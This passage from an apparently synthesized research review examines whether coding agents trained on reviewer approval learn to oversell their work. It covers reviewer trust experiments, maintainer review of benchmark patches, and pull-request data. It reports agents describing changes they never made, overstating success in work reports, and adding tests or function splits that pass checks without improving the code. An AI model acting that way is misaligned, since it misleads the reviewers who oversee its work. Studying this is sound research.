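Participants reported the most trust with the fullest explanations, but they followed the AI most often with only the reasons. Every written response that disputed or doubted the AI's rationale came from participants with the fullest explanations. One of them noticed that the argument seemed to contradict the recommendation and decided against the AI. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail makes a recommendation more credible but also gives a developer more to object to.

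If that is right, an agent rewarded for approval would do best by giving a few plausible reasons and little that a reviewer could check against the code. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the drop in agreement from 89.2% to 77.5% wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A bug in the random assignment also paired some pull requests with one level of explanation more often than another, so differences between the pull requests may account for part of the drop.

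The AI's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't say whether explanations help people detect flawed advice, and they propose a further experiment with deliberately wrong recommendations. They did measure how often participants went against the project's decision, and therefore against the AI's recommendation. Participants who saw only the recommendation did so in a third of cases.

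### Stated caution and actual decisions

Many reviewers say they treat an agent's work more strictly than a person's. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% reported lower initial trust in the AI's pull requests, and 61% said they required more evidence for them. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block approval of AI work, compared with 19.4% for human work.

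The survey also asked what evidence would be enough to approve a pull request. For AI-written pull requests, 55.2% of respondents chose their own reasoning through critical cases, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones, and fewer relied on test coverage. Reviewers are right that tests may miss things, but the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study often failed at choosing the critical cases.

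Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, tested what people do rather than what they believe they do. They asked 385 developers whether to accept a suggested revision to a piece of code, labelled as written by a human or an AI. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity made people more likely to accept wrong revisions. Rahman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written, though the machine there was an older repair tool.

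The finding about complexity agrees with Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, in which the trained model's tangled programs were harder to find fault with. Kaufman and colleagues' results are less clear. The wrong assertions in their study were somewhat more complex than the correct ones by one measure, but that didn't explain why people missed the errors. Complexity probably matters more when reviewers have more code to follow.

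Reviewers may also grow less cautious as they review more agent code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests across 11,429 reviews. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell, and the agents' pull requests didn't get smaller.

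The rise in approvals followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar, which counts against the explanation that newer agents were better. The study attributes the rise to habit and growing workload. But size is a crude measure of difficulty, and nobody checked whether the additional approvals were mistakes. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks the agents handled well and stopped commenting on them. If the cause is habit, reviewers are becoming less careful with experience, whereas in Lang and colleagues' theory the problem shrinks as evaluators learn how the agent really behaves.

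### Maintainers judging patches that had passed the tests

Long-time maintainers of a codebase may be harder to fool than survey participants. In an experiment from March 2026, four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, wrote the patches to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tests people had screened for fairness. By the study's counts, 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they would any pull request, without knowing which came from an AI, and either accepted them or requested changes.

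Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, so to measure how often they reject good patches, the researchers mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these.

The researchers divided each model's maintainer approval rate by that figure, 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% became 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected. The automated score needed no adjustment because all of the human patches passed the tests. On average, the maintainers' score was 34.9 points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that the maintainers approved about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

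The adjustment is easier to assess with the earlier formula for overall approval, A = c·a + (1 − c)·b, where *c* is now the share of patches that deserve to be merged. Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer for *c* if the maintainers approve 68% of deserving patches (*a*) and none of the others (*b*). They approved about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, which makes *c* about 58%. But if they also approved one in ten undeserving patches, then

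c = (0.39 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 0.50,

and only half of the patches that passed deserved merging. The division therefore makes the AI patches look better than they are if the maintainers let any bad ones through.

The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 29 points, so the direction of the result is safe, though its exact size is uncertain. The researchers' margin of error doesn't account for this uncertainty.

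### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. Most rejections of these patches must therefore have been requests for a bit more work. A project may also now require something it didn't when the patch was first merged. But in training, a request for minor changes and a rejection of broken code could give an agent the same negative reward, unless the developer separates the two.

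For the AI patches, the maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- *Core functionality*: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, or its fix had bugs.
- *Breaks other code*: the patch fixed the issue but damaged something else.
- *Code quality*: the patch was too long, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

Rejections for core functionality matter most here because every one of these patches had passed tests written to check whether the issue was fixed, so the maintainers were reporting faults that the tests had missed. The mix of rejection reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more core faults among its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 did noticeably worse than the Claude models.

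The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, for 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They approved a failing patch for only one issue, which the researchers count as an error in the tests. Even if the maintainers were the ones who were wrong, the result suggests a false approval rate far below the 51% in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment. The sample is tiny and not random, and patches that fail their tests may be easy to fault. But the result is a reason to doubt that people who know a project well approve half of the wrong changes it receives.

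Several conditions made the review unlike ordinary code review. The patches applied to old versions of the code, so the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual checks and relied on being told that the patches had passed. The researchers asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would respond to the comments and try again, so the results don't show what the models could have achieved with feedback. A maintainer may have recognised some of the human patches, or guessed from the style which ones an AI had written. The newest model dates from late 2025, and the rejection rates may be quite different for the agents of October 2026.

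### Combining two imperfect checks

If a project replaced its reviewers with automated tests, it would miss the faults that only maintainers find and lose their knowledge of quality. If it relied only on review, it would approve wrong changes that tests could have caught and reject some good ones. How much harm each choice does depends on how the errors combine. As a made-up example, suppose an agent opens 100 pull requests, of which 60 are correct. The tests pass every correct change and catch 30 of the 40 wrong ones. The reviewers approve 74% of correct changes and 51% of wrong ones, as in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment.

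| Check (invented figures) | Correct changes merged | Wrong changes merged | Share of merged changes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Review only | 44 | 20 | 69% |
| Tests, then review | 44 | 5 | 90% |

Using reviewers as well as tests halves the number of wrong changes accepted, but the reviewers also send back 16 correct changes. The gain would be larger with reviewers as discerning as the four maintainers may be.

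The calculation assumes that reviewers judge the ten wrong changes that pass the tests as well as they judge wrong changes in general. Those ten are likely to be subtler, which would make the reviewers' contribution smaller than it appears in the table. Training on approval could shrink it further, because the agent loses reward only for the faults that reviewers notice. At the approval rates in the assertion experiment, correcting a wrong change would raise its chance of approval by only 23 percentage points, about half the 45 in the earlier invented example. An agent that learned mainly from such reviewers would therefore have a weaker incentive to get the code right.

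## How agents describe their pull requests and how reviewers respond

In ordinary projects, agents usually write their own pull request descriptions, and reviewers rely on them to decide how much checking a change needs. In the experiments on reviewers, by contrast, researchers chose the code and often the accompanying text. Many pull requests from ordinary projects are public, so researchers can compare the agents' descriptions with the code changes and with how people responded.

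Most of this research uses the *AIDev* dataset (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in 116,211 repositories up to August 1, 2025. For the 33,596 pull requests in repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), it also includes comments, review verdicts and diffs. Codex wrote 65% of this subset and Claude Code just over 1%, according to the counts in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

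Researchers can use these records to test, for example, whether structured descriptions are correlated with quick merges, but not whether training on approval made an agent write that way. AIDev records which agent opened a pull request but not how its developer trained it, and it doesn't contain the same agent before and after such training. The agents are also more than a year old, so their error rates may not hold for agents in October 2026.

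### What a merge means in these data

A merge in AIDev is weak evidence that an independent person judged the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61.4% of the 33,596 pull requests had no review. Of the rest, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI tools. People took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests, and 28% of their comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check.

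These figures probably exaggerate the neglect. Duma and colleagues count 39,122 reviews, the same as the number of discussion comments in AIDev. AIDev stores approvals and comments on particular lines separately, so their count may miss people who approved a change without joining the discussion. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) includes all three kinds of record and finds written feedback on 22% of the pull requests, excluding known bots. Even so, many merges probably mean only that the developer who requested the change was satisfied with it.

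### Descriptions that don't fit the diff

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that clearly don't match the code. They kept 23,247 closed pull requests from the smaller AIDev set and gave each a similarity score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3·s_s + 0.4·s_f + 0.3·s_t

- s_s (scope) measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code.
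- s_f (file types) measures whether the diff touches the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests.
- s_t (task type) measures whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix.

A score below 0.61 counts as high message-code inconsistency. Because of the weights, a pull request with a file-type score (s_f) of 0 can reach only 0.6, so the method always flags it. A pull request with a zero on either of the other parts can still reach 0.7 and pass.

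The agent's description of the hotel's date fix would probably pass easily. It is short, like the diff, and it reads like the description of a bug fix. It also mentions tests, and the diff contains two. The score doesn't depend on whether the function parses 03/04/2026 correctly.

The method flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. Two annotators then sorted 432 partial or complete mismatches into eight types. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes that it had not made, which Gong and colleagues call phantom changes. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it contained placeholder or boilerplate text. Many of these cases came from pull requests that the score had flagged, so the percentages partly reflect which mismatches the score can detect.

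### Why the 1.7% is uncertain

To check the score, the annotators read 600 pull requests and labelled each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. The score flagged 55% of the misaligned descriptions, and 74% of its flags were correct. That is about 23 of 42 misaligned descriptions, plus 8 false alarms, so a few different labels would have changed both rates noticeably.

Gong and colleagues also tried an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the sample, it caught 79% of the misaligned descriptions, but only 8% of its flags were right. It flagged 60% of all the pull requests, so most of those flags are false alarms.

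A simple correction multiplies the share of flagged pull requests by the share of flags that were right, then divides by the share of true cases caught:

- Similarity score: 1.7% × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 2.4%
- Embedding model: 60% × 0.083 / 0.786 ≈ 6.3%

Both calculations estimate the same quantity, so at least one of them is well off. The likely reason is that Gong and colleagues selected the sample to cover different agents, tasks and score ranges. Its error rates may not hold for the full collection, where nearly all pull requests score above the threshold. If the annotators would have judged even 2% of those misaligned, that would add about 450 cases to the roughly 300 that the score found. The true rate of clear mismatches is probably a few percent, and including partial mismatches, which the 1.7% leaves out, would raise it.

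### What happened to the flagged pull requests

Developers merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The flagged ones that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 hours of wasted effort per pull request, but it measures waiting time, not the time people spent working.

Copilot accounts for much of the gap in acceptance between flagged pull requests and the rest. It wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and developers merged only 8 of them. For the other four agents together, the figures imply that developers merged 62% of the flagged pull requests and about 82% of the rest, a smaller gap of about 20 points.

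Many of Copilot's flagged pull requests may have been unfinished attempts. Phantom changes made up 74% of its mismatches. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for work-in-progress labels or phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer who closes an empty pull request does so because there is nothing to merge, not to punish dishonesty. Flagged pull requests also drew fewer comments than others (0.37 against 0.64 on average), which fits abandoned work better than reviewers catching false claims.

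The link between mismatch and rejection also appears outside Copilot. Developers merged 62.5% of Codex's flagged pull requests and 87.2% of its others, and the link persisted in a statistical model that accounted for the agent, the task and the size of the change. For Cursor and Devin, the differences were smaller and could be due to chance.

Reviewers probably tend to reject changes whose descriptions visibly fail to match the code, which suggests that crude overselling is a poor way to win approval. An agent rewarded for merges would lose reward by describing tests it never wrote, so training should discourage such claims or encourage the agent to write the tests.

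The method detects only mismatches that show up when the description is compared with the diff. It would miss an agent that guesses at ambiguous dates and reports "full support for international date formats", because the agent has changed the right files in the way it describes. The pressure that removes visible mismatches would not discourage this description, and could favour it if reviewers believed it. The low merge rate of flagged pull requests is therefore not evidence that reviewers also reject overstated claims of correctness.

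### Claims that match the diff but not the result

Agents appear to overstate their success far more often than they misdescribe the diff. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied the reports that agents give developers in conversation. They compared 435 reports, at most one from each randomly sampled session, with records of what the agent had done. In 162 of the reports (37.2%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported.

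This can't be compared directly with the 1.7%, because the reports are chat messages rather than pull-request descriptions, and a claim could count as unfaithful if the agent lacked adequate evidence for it, even if it turned out to be true. But many people use both kinds of text to decide whether to accept work they didn't watch.

Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent overstated the success of its work. In 20.9%, it promised behaviour under some condition that the code didn't handle, as in the date fix. For example, one agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But for tables whose keys already combined several columns, the code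 stopped before the step that ensured the indexes existed.

In another case, a plugin for a coding tool kept hanging when the tool started. The agent rebuilt the plugin, tested it with a stand-in for the real service and told the user it should start normally. It hung again on the user's next try. Both agents had done real work and run real tests, so neither report would have looked suspicious beside its diff. Users caught all 339 claims, so the proportions may differ among false claims that nobody noticed.

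Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the agents' reports and full working records and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found about 60% of the claims that annotators had marked. With more detailed guidance, based on the types of claim in the study, it found 87%. A reviewer who reads only the pull request has much less information, because the evidence is often in the session log.

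### Structure, politeness and merge rates

Descriptions also vary in style. Watanabe and colleagues measured the length of descriptions in the smaller AIDev set and counted headings, lists, code blocks, emojis and 15 polite expressions such as "please" and "happy to". They compared each agent's style with the responses its pull requests received. They counted pull requests that were still open as not merged, which partly explains why most of their merge rates are lower than Gong and colleagues' figures.

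| Agent | Description style | Reviewers' comments | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | Few or brief | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | Most often negative | 65.2% | 0.9 hours |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | Longest and most often positive | 59.0% | 2.0 hours |
| Devin | Titles follow a standard format | Few or brief | 53.8% | 8.9 hours |
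| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | Most numerous, mostly neutral | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |

Five agents are too few to show that headings and lists get code merged, especially since they differ in much more than style, including the tasks people give them and the projects that use them. Codex's median time of 0.02 hours is a little over a minute, which is hardly enough to read a description and a diff. Many of its users had probably decided to merge before the pull request existed, for instance because they had already seen the change elsewhere. Watanabe and colleagues also warn that structured descriptions may simply accompany easier tasks or better code.

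Polite descriptions don't seem to have helped much. Cursor's were notably polite, yet it received the highest share of negative comments. Developers still merged its pull requests more often than any other agent's except Codex's, so the tone of review comments is a poor guide to whether a pull request gets merged.

Older data on human programmers allow a better comparison because they cover many authors within the same projects. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed about 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects, using data up to 2019. The study used a language model to identify the parts of each description and controlled for factors such as change size and the author's earlier contributions.

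Pull requests whose descriptions explained the code had 12 to 20% higher odds of being merged, and those that told reviewers what kind of feedback the author wanted had 64 to 72% higher odds. Odds differ from probabilities, so if developers merged 80% of the pull requests that didn't say what feedback the author wanted, 72% higher odds would mean that they merged about 87% of those that did. Describing how the author tested the change made no detectable difference.

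This gives some support to the idea that presentation affects approval, though careful authors may write both better code and better descriptions. The finding about tests suggests that assurances alone may not win many merges. But in 2019 a clear explanation took effort, so reviewers could learn something about the author from it, whereas an agent can produce one for any change, good or bad.

In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents said they were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even when automated checks had passed. This held for all eight types of change. The difference was largest for refactoring, which restructures code without changing its behaviour, where 146 respondents rated the AI's change lower than the human's and 21 rated it higher. An agent trained on these reviewers' approval would have reason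 to explain more, but whether its explanations became more accurate would depend on how well the reviewers checked them.

Presentation may influence automated judges too. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, had a language model judge whether pull requests contained suitable evidence that someone had verified the change. Across 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same repositories, matched by date and approximate size, the model found evidence missing less often in the agents' pull requests. Differences in linked issues, included tests and size accounted for 34 to 60% of the gap in how often the evidence was complete.

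Dautovi and Wu conclude that the model's judgement partly reflects presentation. Their evidence is weak, because the method agreed with human labels on only 4 to 60% of cases, depending on the type of evidence, and the two human raters barely agreed with each other. Tests included in a pull request also help verify the code, so they are more than presentation. The possibility that presentation affects judgement still matters for training, because a reward model that reads descriptions could be swayed in the same way.

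### Are agents' descriptions closer to the code than people's?

Two studies compare how closely agents' and people's pull request descriptions resemble their code changes, and they reach slightly different answers. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compares 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones. It measures shared vocabulary and uses two embedding models to measure similarity of meaning. Agents' descriptions were slightly closer to their diffs on every measure. With CodeBERT, one of the embedding models, the median similarity was 0.938 for agents and 0.935 for people.

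Pham and Ghaleb (2026) sampled 647 agent and 571 human pull requests in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*. To test commit messages, they had a model write a message from the diff and compared it with the actual one. Agents scored a median of 0.72 and people 0.68. To test pull request descriptions, they compared each description with the commit messages, and agents scored slightly lower than people (0.86 against 0.88). They infer that agents describe individual steps well but are worse at summarising the whole change.

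Neither comparison suggests that agents' descriptions generally fail to match their code. The differences are small, but Ogenrwot and Businge left out rejected pull requests, where the worst mismatches are likely to be. Pham and Ghaleb's measure for whole pull requests compares two texts written by the agent, so a false claim that appears in both would raise the score.

Similarity is also a poor measure of whether a description is true. "Reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April" and "reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March" share almost all their words, and either would closely resemble a diff about dates. Most of the CodeBERT scores fell between 0.9 and 1.0, leaving little room to distinguish good descriptions from misleading ones. The embedding model that Gong and colleagues tried could not reliably separate mismatched descriptions from sound ones either.

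### The same diff with different descriptions

To measure the effect of a description, an experiment would have to show reviewers the same diff with randomly assigned descriptions. For the date fix, one description could admit that the function guesses, another could leave this out, and a third could claim full support and thorough testing. The experiment would also need a correct version of each change, to show whether a description affects how well reviewers tell correct code from incorrect code or only how readily they approve it. The main result would be the share of incorrect changes that reviewers approve with each description.

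No published experiment appears to vary how authors describe their code in pull requests shown to human reviewers, but several come close. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code, three of them with bugs that researchers had inserted or selected. Randomly assigned labels gave the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. Rank biased the ratings, but the AI label did not. This experiment and the other labelling experiments that Rahman and colleagues review varied what reviewers were told about the author, not the author's description of the code.

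*Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) varies a description that participants read before they see the code, but it measures how understandable they find the code rather than whether they think it is correct. In the earlier experiment it builds on, a made-up comprehensibility score strongly shifted people's own ratings. Kaufman and colleagues' study of assertions comes closest, because it varied the comments and participants judged correctness, but those comments described a single line of code and weren't an author's case for merging a change.

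To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false approval rate from 40% to 50%, the experiment would need about 390 independent judgements of wrong changes for each description. This is feasible, since Singh and colleagues recruited 385 developers, each of whom could review several changes.

A further experiment could test whether training on approval makes descriptions more persuasive. The model would describe the same finished diffs before and after training, and reviewers would judge each diff with one of the two descriptions. Because the code would be identical, any rise in approval of wrong changes would come from how training changed the descriptions.

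## What agents put in the code to satisfy reviewers, and how long it lasts

An agent trained on approval could also add code to please reviewers, such as extra checks, comments and tests. Good programmers add these too, so their presence alone doesn't show that an agent is trying to please reviewers.

### When good practice becomes appeasement

An addition to the code counts as appeasement here if it raises the chance of approval without improving the program's behavior or making it easier to maintain. The fix for the hotel's dates could include a useful or an appeasing version of each addition below.

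| Addition | Good practice | Appeasement |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive check | The spreadsheet reader removes empty dates before anything uses them | The date function checks again for the empty dates that the reader has already removed |
| Comment | A note explains that French hotels write the day first | A note above each line repeats what the line does |
| Test | The test requires a French hotel's 03/04/2026 to become 3 April | The test requires only that the function return some date |
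| Splitting a long function | Each part does a job that people can understand and test separately | The parts make sense only together, and the split gets them under a complexity limit |

Many projects limit cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of decision points in a function, such as conditions and loops, plus one. If the limit is 10, a function with 11 decision points fails because its complexity is 12. An agent can pass the check by splitting it into two functions with 6 and 5 decision points, which have complexities of 7 and 6. The program still makes the same 11 decisions, but a reader now has to follow them across two functions.

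To apply the criterion, a researcher would show reviewers the change with and without the addition and compare approval rates. The researcher would then check whether removing the addition makes the program fail or slows later work on it. Maintainability is the hardest part to judge. The repeated check for empty dates does nothing today but would matter if someone replaced the spreadsheet reader, so sensible maintainers could disagree about it. The criterion applies to single additions, regardless of why the agent made them, whereas overjustification is a comparison between whole agents.

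### What reviewers ask for and reject

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, sorted 340 review comments by topic. The comments were on merged pull requests that developers had made with four coding agents. Among core developers, who contribute most to a project, 52.8% of comments were about how easy the code would be to understand and change, including its organisation, names and documentation, and 24.9% were about whether it worked. Among other developers, the shares were 59.3% and 18.3%.

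A model trained on such comments would get more examples about structure and style than about correctness. Reviewers may still care more about correctness but comment on it less because functional faults are rarer in these pull requests or harder to notice. The sample leaves out rejected pull requests, and only 1,501 of the 6,819 merged ones had any review comments.

Rejections contain even less information about correctness. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 that the same developers had made without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests, 59 had no explanation. Another 11 were rejected in favor of a different solution, 5 existed only to trigger automated checks, 3 were too large to review and 3 had become obsolete.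 Only one rejection was explicitly for introducing bugs or breaking something that worked. Training an agent on these outcomes would often penalize it for reasons unrelated to its code.

Of the 475 merged Claude Code pull requests, 214 received further commits between the agent's first submission and the merge, and 102 of those included bug fixes. Other common revisions were to documentation (29.0% of the 214), structure (27.1%), style (23.4%) and tests (16.4%). If a developer rewarded agents for merges, all 102 would count as successes, even though the original code needed repair. Claude helped with 41.1% of the revisions, so a later commit doesn't always mean that a person rewrote the code.

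### Comments, error handling and tests

The measurements below show whether agents' code has the features that appeasing reviewers would produce, but not whether training on approval caused those features. The closest reported link to training is GitHub's early completion model, which learned to pad its suggestions with comments, but GitHub doesn't attribute the padding to code reviewers.

Claude Code pull requests added a median of 48 lines when first submitted, compared with 24 for the others. The extra lines don't appear to be mainly documentation. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' and people's changes in 3,858 Python pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Agents added an average of 16.5 lines of multi-line strings, which Python programmers use mostly for documentation, and people added 15.8, a difference that could be due to chance. But people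 removed far more (26.3 lines against 8.5), so agents may leave outdated documentation in place. In one of Watanabe and colleagues' cases, a developer had to delete installation instructions that no longer applied. The comparison doesn't count ordinary one-line comments, which are the most likely to repeat the code beneath them.

The evidence suggests that agents can handle errors too leniently. In one project, a Claude Code pull request treated failed file operations as warnings, and a later commit made these failures stop the program so that it wouldn't continue with corrupted data. In another pull request to the same project, serious errors in parallel tasks did not reach the main program until someone added a way to report them. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that such optimistic error handling is frequent in agents' code, but they describe only these two cases. Code that catches an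 error, prints a warning and continues may satisfy a reviewer who looks only for some kind of error handling.

Agents write many tests. Among merged pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues examined by hand, 18.8% of those made with Claude Code added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the others. One pull request raised a project's test coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing, from 70% to 94%. But coverage doesn't depend on what the tests require. A test that calls a date function and accepts any date covers the function as well as a test that accepts only the correct date. Researchers could measure how well the tests check the code by deliberately adding small faults and counting how many the tests catch.

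Weak tests may also face little scrutiny. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The highest rate for any type of human change was 14%. If nobody reads the tests, an agent gains nothing from making them thorough. It may still gain something from including them, but the evidence for this is thin. Qi and colleagues detected no difference in acceptance when a speed fix included tests, and in the older human data, describing the tests made no detectable difference either.

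Developers merge some pull requests without testing them. Cynthia and colleagues looked at pull requests where the same person assigned the task and merged the result. Core developers merged 11.2% of theirs without running any automated checks, and other developers merged 19.1%.

### Redundant code and calm reviewers

Reusing existing functions makes a codebase easier to maintain, because when two functions do the same job, someone who fixes a bug in one may forget the other. Suppose the booking site already has a function that reads dates by each hotel's convention for its invoices. An agent that writes a second one creates redundant code, even if the new function works correctly.

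Huang and colleagues measured redundancy in 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI. They used an embedding model to compare every new function *f* in a pull request with every function *g* already in the project, and kept the highest similarity:

MRS = max over f of ( max over g of similarity(f, g) ).

They also tried to exclude functions that the pull request had only moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a statistically significant difference.

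Because the score is a maximum, a pull request with many new functions has more chances of a high score. The paper also doesn't explain how it scored pull requests that add no functions. If these scored 0 and all others averaged 0.6, the two averages could arise because 48% of agents' pull requests added functions, compared with 26% of people's. Such a difference is plausible, since Pham and Ghaleb found that 43% of agents' pull requests in AIDev added features, compared with 28% of people's. Agents may well reuse less code, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

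Huang and colleagues used a model to classify review comments from the larger Python collection as neutral or as one of six emotions. Most were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often classified as neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's were more often classified as angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. They conclude that reviewers tolerate redundancy because the code looks plausible on the surface.

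That conclusion goes beyond the data, because the redundancy scores come from one project and the emotion data from many. The study doesn't test whether reviewers were calmer about the more redundant pull requests. The emotion model was trained on general English. Reviewers may also have less reason to get angry with a program. The method can't measure reactions that reviewers don't write down, and *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests made by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

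Huang and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may explain the disconnect, because it rewards code that looks correct and helpful. They didn't test this, and their results would look the same if agents duplicated functions because they hadn't found the existing ones. Redundancy also doesn't fit the criterion for appeasement well, since nothing suggests that reviewers approve a change more readily because it duplicates something. Redundancy is better described as a fault that reviewers rarely see, since the diff shows the new function but not the old one. Training on approval would do little to correct such a fault, even if it didn't make the fault worse.

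### Three days or thirty-four

Poor code that passes review may soon need replacing. Pham and Ghaleb tracked functions and classes that agents and people had added in TypeScript, Python and Go. Later commits removed 7.33% of those added by agents and 4.10% of those added by people. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's.

The medians appear to describe only the symbols that somebody removed, about 540 of the agents' 7,338 and 330 of people's 8,089. More than 92% of the agents' symbols were still in the code, as far as the data showed. The method finds symbols by matching text patterns in diffs, so it can miss some and miscount others.

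Pham and Ghaleb attribute the early removals to the tasks agents receive, which more often involve documentation and tests. In one documentation change, for example, a function disappeared after two days. Merging changes faster could also make functions disappear sooner, even if the code is no worse. If a typical function lasts for 100 changes, it lasts about 33 days in a project that merges 3 changes a day and about 3 days in one that merges 30.

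Codex wrote most of the agents' pull requests but became available only in May 2025, and the pull requests in AIDev end on August 1. If the search for removals also stopped on August 1, no Codex function could have lasted more than 11 weeks before its removal, while people's functions from January could have lasted up to seven months. This would shorten the agents' median time to removal. It would also hide later removals of agents' code, so the true gap in removal rates could be larger than the one reported.

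Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, got a different result from the same collection of pull requests. They followed 648,959 lines of code from 215 established projects until the end of 2025, which gave every line at least five months in which it could be changed. They compared agents' lines with people's lines in the same project, so that differences between fast and slow projects wouldn't affect the comparison. They also weighted each pull request equally so that a few huge ones wouldn't dominate the result.

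By the end of 2025, developers had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of people's. The hazard ratio was 0.83, so at any given time, an agent's unmodified line was about 17% less likely to change than a person's. There was no difference in the first two weeks, when Pham and Ghaleb found the sharpest contrast. Agents' lines were still less likely to change overall when Rahman and colleagues compared pull requests for the same type of task. However, the difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex, and it was no longer significant when every line counted equally.

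Later, in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) varied nine measurement choices in 88 analyses of the same code. Code from the four agents that work under a developer's supervision almost always lasted at least as long as people's code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on these choices. When the researchers treated each line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than people's code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. But when they accounted for lines in the same project changing together, it changed sooner in only 3, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

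How often code needs fixing is more relevant than how long it lasts, and the results on that slightly favor people over agents. According to Rahman and colleagues, Xia and Miller found that agents' lines changed about as often as people's overall but were corrected more often (hazard ratio 1.49). Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found 62% higher odds that an agent's pull request would need a fix within 30 days. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed people's. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they identified bug fixes.

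As with the edits that persisted in Cursor's tests, long survival is weak evidence that code is correct, because wrong code can look right. If training on approval made faults harder to notice, code could last longer because people would take longer to find and fix them.

### How much a flat revert rate proves

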